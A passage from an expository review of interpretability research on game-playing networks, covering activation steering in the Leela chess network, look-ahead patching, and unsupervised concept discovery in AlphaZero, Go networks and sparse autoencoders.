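where g is the direction that most increases the network's preference for a concept, n is the average size of the layer's activations, and α sets the strength. They estimated g from positions in general play, not from puzzles. The best result came from making the network care less about the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

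In the general set, the same change solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129. Changes of the same size in random directions did much worse, so the gain is unlikely to come from disruption alone. It is therefore plausible that a preference for safety keeps Leela from playing the correct moves.

However, steering does not show that the network had already found the solutions. In the general set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. (The rates and the 519 new solutions imply group sizes of roughly 450 and 690.) Puzzle answers are often checks, captures and sacrifices, so a network that plays such moves more often will solve more puzzles even if it calculates no better. The difference between the two rates is more informative than the 71.7%, because it suggests that steering works better on puzzles that some layer had already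 solved.

### Luck, habit or look-ahead

An unsolved puzzle counts as forgotten if just one of the many layers ranked the right move first. Early layers favor captures, so some will rank the right move first because it is a capture, or by chance. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues also operates in these puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could use for this test, the effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the effects of patching a random square. Probes decoded that landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

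This shows that look-ahead is present and influences the probability of the correct move. In a mate-in-two puzzle, for example, cutting the link in L12H12 reduced that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. But a middle layer might have ranked the correct move first even without look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran a test on the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first at layer 13. They cut the link in L12H12 and a similar one in a layer 13 head, which partly compensates when the first is missing. The correct move lost first place in 32.2% of the puzzles. As a control, they instead cut the strongest other link in each of the two heads, and the correct move lost first place in 8.4%. This figure is above zero partly because the correct move often leads only narrowly at this layer.

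By this measure, look-ahead was decisive in about a quarter of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. Habit or look-ahead could explain the remaining puzzles. Leela therefore does compute some solutions that it then discards, but probably in well under 8,648 puzzles.

The value head does not clearly provide separate evidence. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose, but this comparison requires feeding the network both later positions. When the network receives the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, against 63.0% in solved puzzles.

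Even that 21.6% adds little. The value of a position s should equal the average value of the positions that can follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

V(s) = Σ π(m) V(s after m)

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The chance of winning that the value head still estimates therefore corresponds to the probability that the policy still gives to good moves, and is not a sign that the value head detects a win that the policy does not.

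### A skill already on display

Researchers need the puzzles' answers to identify a forgotten one. Without them, someone who saw that layer 12 and the final output ranked different moves first would do better to trust the output, since the full network is about 900 Elo points stronger than layer 12. Researchers could instead use the value head to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best evaluation. This should find the correct move in most forgotten puzzles without an answer key. However, it is a one-move search, so it tests a stronger player than the policy alone.

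The network also finds sacrifices and follows them up in thousands of similar puzzles. Anyone who had watched it solve those puzzles would already know that it could play such moves, so a forgotten puzzle shows that the network uses this skill inconsistently.

### Does training reward the safe move?

Another possible explanation for forgotten puzzles is that search during training also favoured the safe move. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of search, not to solve puzzles, so the last layer would then be matching its training target. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle with the original settings. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. By the measure used in training, layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was in 77.5% of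 cases.

The final layer therefore makes a mistake by the standard of its own training. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in the training games, where preferring safety would usually have been sensible. This rules out a fault in the training target, but it does not show whether the middle layers found the move by look-ahead or by habit.

With enough search, the complete engine also plays the correct move. It needs more search than it would with the policy from layer 13, because the final layer gives the move a low probability and so the search tries it later. In puzzles that the network solves on its own, however, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

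## Finding concepts that nobody listed in advance

Most studies of game-playing agents start from a concept the researchers have chosen. A probe tests only for the concept it was trained to detect, so if AlphaZero had learned a useful idea that no chess book describes, all 209 probes could have missed it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that a fixed list biases the picture of the network towards the concepts on the list. Researchers have tried to find unlisted concepts in the probes' errors, the structure of the activations, human commentary and the agent's search.

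### What a probe gets wrong

A probe's errors may be noise, or they may have something in common. McGrath and colleagues studied the errors of the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained AlphaZero network. They computed the squared error (c − ĉ)² for each test position, where c is Stockfish's score and ĉ is the probe's prediction, and examined the worst 0.05%, about 15 positions out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's predicted score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could take Black's queen, often without giving up a piece in return.

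They trace the disagreement to how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper while pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that the search will find anyway. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and its network must then evaluate a position in which a queen is about to be captured. The probe apparently detected this evaluation, although it was not in the probe's labels.

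Chance is an implausible explanation, because even if Black's queen could be taken in one position out of five, 12 out of 12 would come up only about four times in a billion. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not adjust the cut-off. But someone had to look at the boards and notice what they shared. That feature was already on the list and is familiar to every chess player, and someone looking at the boards might have mistaken a less familiar one for noise.

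### Splitting a layer into parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation needs no labels at all. In AlphaZero, each layer holds 256 numbers for every square, none of them negative. McGrath and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for 10,000 positions and stacked them in a table Z with one row per square, 640,000 rows in all. They then looked for 36 lists of 256 numbers, called factors, from which they could approximately rebuild every row:

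minimise ‖Z − ΩF‖², with no negative entries in Ω or F

The matrix F contains the factors, and Ω contains 36 weights for each square, one for the amount of each factor. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, factors add together and cannot cancel one another, which tends to make each one a recognisable part. For a given position, the weights of one factor form an 8 × 8 picture that can be laid over the board.

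Some of the factors could be interpreted in chess terms. One marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally. In the first layer it covered only moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended it, consistent with the gradual rise in probe scores for threats. A factor in layer 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another appeared to mark the moves available to the side to play, with larger weights on better moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it may be involved in choosing the move.

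They checked these interpretations on 50 randomly chosen positions, and the interpretations held in most of them. They caution that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, preferably one that changes the input. For the last factor, one could compare its weights with the policy's probabilities, or remove it and see whether the policy changes.

The method produced 720 factors across the 20 layers, and most of those in later layers remain unexplained. The method may have used too many or too few factors, the values stored for a square may no longer relate to that square, or the factors may represent something too complex to recognise. In the journal article, McGrath and colleagues cite the interpretable factors as further support that the network encodes concepts people can understand. This support is limited because people can only pick out the factors they understand.

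In a simpler analysis of single activations, McGrath and colleagues measured the covariance between each activation and the presence of each piece on each square, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Some activations responded to the same pattern in all 20 layers, such as opposing pawns in the centre. Others changed from layer to layer, including one that went from detecting a central bishop to detecting a knight that attacks the same central square. The covariances also pick up coincidences. For example, an activation for a small group of pieces near the centre also seemed to respond to rooks in the corners, because that group occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved.

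### Labels from Go commentary

Some concepts have a name but no definition that a programmer could write. Go players, for example, speak of *sente*, roughly the initiative, and of good and bad shape. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments on games. They collected 9,524 full-size games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, with 458,182 comments. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained, then trained linear probes to predict each term from a network's activations for the position under discussion.

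They did this for two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning like AlphaZero's predecessor. As a control, they trained probes for 60 ordinary words. The table gives the AUC at the best layer for some of the Go terms.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
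| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Move that demands an answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. However, the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to the word's correlation with certain Go concepts.

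A similar correlation could raise the scores of the terms at the top of the table. Pincers and fuseki belong to the early part of the game, so a probe that measured only how full the board was would do fairly well on both. This can't fully explain the results for the 30 terms, because a weighted sum of the raw board gives the number of stones, yet the probes for most terms did best on later layers.

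The labels are also noisy. A reviewer may mention a ladder that never occurred, or leave an atari unmentioned because both players can see it. The probe therefore predicts what a reviewer would remark on, which can differ from what is on the board. Tomlin and colleagues could write rules for some patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls). Probes for these patterns had an average AUC of 0.98 on the reinforcement learning network, compared with 0.70 for the terms from comments, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to label noise. The rule-based patterns were also clearest in early layers, while the terms peaked later. The researchers take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract properties.

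Researchers who use commentary don't have to define each concept, and the commentary covers ideas they might not have thought of. But it is still limited to concepts that people have words for.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people have not. They released a first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023. They take their labels from AlphaZero's choices. When its search chooses one line of play over another, they assume that some concept guided the choice and is more strongly present along the chosen line.

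Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same depth of a rejected one. They represent the concept as a direction v and find it by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

where T is the depth of the lines. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off one or two moves later supply further constraints. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since a choice between those could be arbitrary.

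As printed, the problem has the useless solution v = 0, so the actual computation must exclude it, for instance by requiring the difference to exceed some margin. A more serious difficulty is that solutions are too easy to find, because one of the two layers used has 16,384 activations and there are only a few dozen inequalities to satisfy. A direction may therefore fit one position and mean nothing in any other, and most of the method consists of filtering out such directions.

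Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, in order to favour advanced ideas. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network, the student. For each v, they collected other positions, called prototypes, that satisfy the same inequalities. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

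In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But those trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions, so the prototypes may be instructive positions in general, and the student may not have improved by learning a single idea that they share.

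The last filter measures novelty. Schut and colleagues computed one set of basis directions from the activations for grandmaster games, uᵢʰ, and another from those for AlphaZero's games, uᵢᵃ. The novelty score compares how well the first k directions of each set can rebuild v:

‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

where β and γ are the best-fitting weights. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. The score shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. A grandmaster might know the idea perfectly well and seldom get to use it.

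### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, made from the concepts' prototypes. They next studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

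| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster plays a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

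All four players improved, but the study is too small to show much about why. Of the 13 concepts, results rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error is too small for their counts. It would be about 0.3 even if the gains and losses were as similar in size as the totals allow (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one). The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

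The study also had no comparison group. Players who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved as much, just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. A stronger study would teach each player some concepts, then test them on both those concepts and others. If players improved only on the concepts they were taught, learning to expect strange moves in general could not explain the gains.

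### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues searched for one direction at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder is designed to find all the important directions in a layer at once. It is meant for layers in superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that in these layers, each activation mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity is spread over several activations.

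The autoencoder is a small network with an encoder, which turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the code. Each number in the code stands for one feature, and the decoder gives each feature a direction. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) states the training objective as minimising the average of

‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ‖enc(x)‖₁

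The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second is an L1 penalty, like the one on the AlphaZero probes, which makes most of the numbers in the code zero.

This method can separate three features even in a layer with only two activations. Suppose the features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle and add up to zero. The activations (−1, 1.74) are twice the second direction, so the code (0, 2, 0) rebuilds them. The code (1, 3, 1) rebuilds them equally well, because adding one unit of every direction changes nothing. But the penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

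It is hard to judge whether such features are the right ones, because nobody has a complete list of what a network represents. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned from the written moves of chess and Othello games. They scored the autoencoders by how well their features matched known facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". They also introduced a training technique, p-annealing, that improved both these scores and the usual scores that need no labels.

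The method may suit board games less well than language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied it to a version of Othello-GPT whose layers have 128 activations. In the higher layers, the number of features active at once sometimes approached 128, whereas comparable work on a language model with 512 activations found only 10 to 20. When there are about as many active features as activations, the features are hardly simpler to read than the activations themselves. So many features are probably active because a player must track the whole board, which makes dozens of facts relevant at every move, and more as the board fills up.

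Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to agents that choose actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents for the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player must discover the rule for sorting objects into buckets. The autoencoder has an additional output that predicts the agent's action scores from the sparse code, which makes the code more likely to keep information that matters for the agent's choices. The paper then scores each feature by its precision for human-defined concepts, such as the shape or bucket selected. Precision here is the share of decisions with the feature active in which the concept is present.

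A feature can have high precision by luck. Suppose the agent picks each of four buckets equally often, and a meaningless feature is active in just three decisions. The chance that all three involve the first bucket is 1 in 64, so among 1,000 such features, about 16 would appear to detect that bucket perfectly. For each concept, the study therefore also measures what share of the relevant decisions the precise features cover. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* addresses the problem more generally by using model-X knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

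*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It compares features with events extracted from recordings of the robot's behaviour. In a game, such events could be picking up a flag or losing a queen. The paper also warns that an agent's activations may not divide cleanly into concepts, because they serve to produce actions.

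### Giving an unlabelled direction a meaning

None of these methods explains what it has found, so someone has to look at the positions where a factor or feature is active and work out what they have in common. Researchers similarly had to recognise tactics in the behaviour clusters of the Capture the Flag agents. People are best at recognising what they already know. Schut and colleagues chose two puzzles to illustrate one of their concepts, but concede that it is not immediately clear what the two have in common.

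The usual checks also rely on known concepts. Schut and colleagues validated their optimisation on labelled chess concepts before using it without labels, and they interpret new concepts partly by relating them to known ones, such as Stockfish's space term. Karvonen and colleagues score features against the placement of pieces. This is a fair test, but an autoencoder that recovers every knight on f3 may still miss a plan that unfolds over 15 moves, and a feature that matches no known concept could be a discovery or an artefact.

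Researchers can test a direction in the agent's activations without naming what it represents. They can alter the direction and see whether the agent's moves change, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans, or use it to select examples and see whether a student learns from them. A positive result would show that the direction matters for play, but not what it represents.

Researchers can also use a direction found in this way as a concept for ordinary probing. They can label each position with the value of v·z, then train probes on earlier checkpoints to see when that property became decodable. Like the progress measures for modular addition, these labels come from the finished network, so this method works only after training ends.
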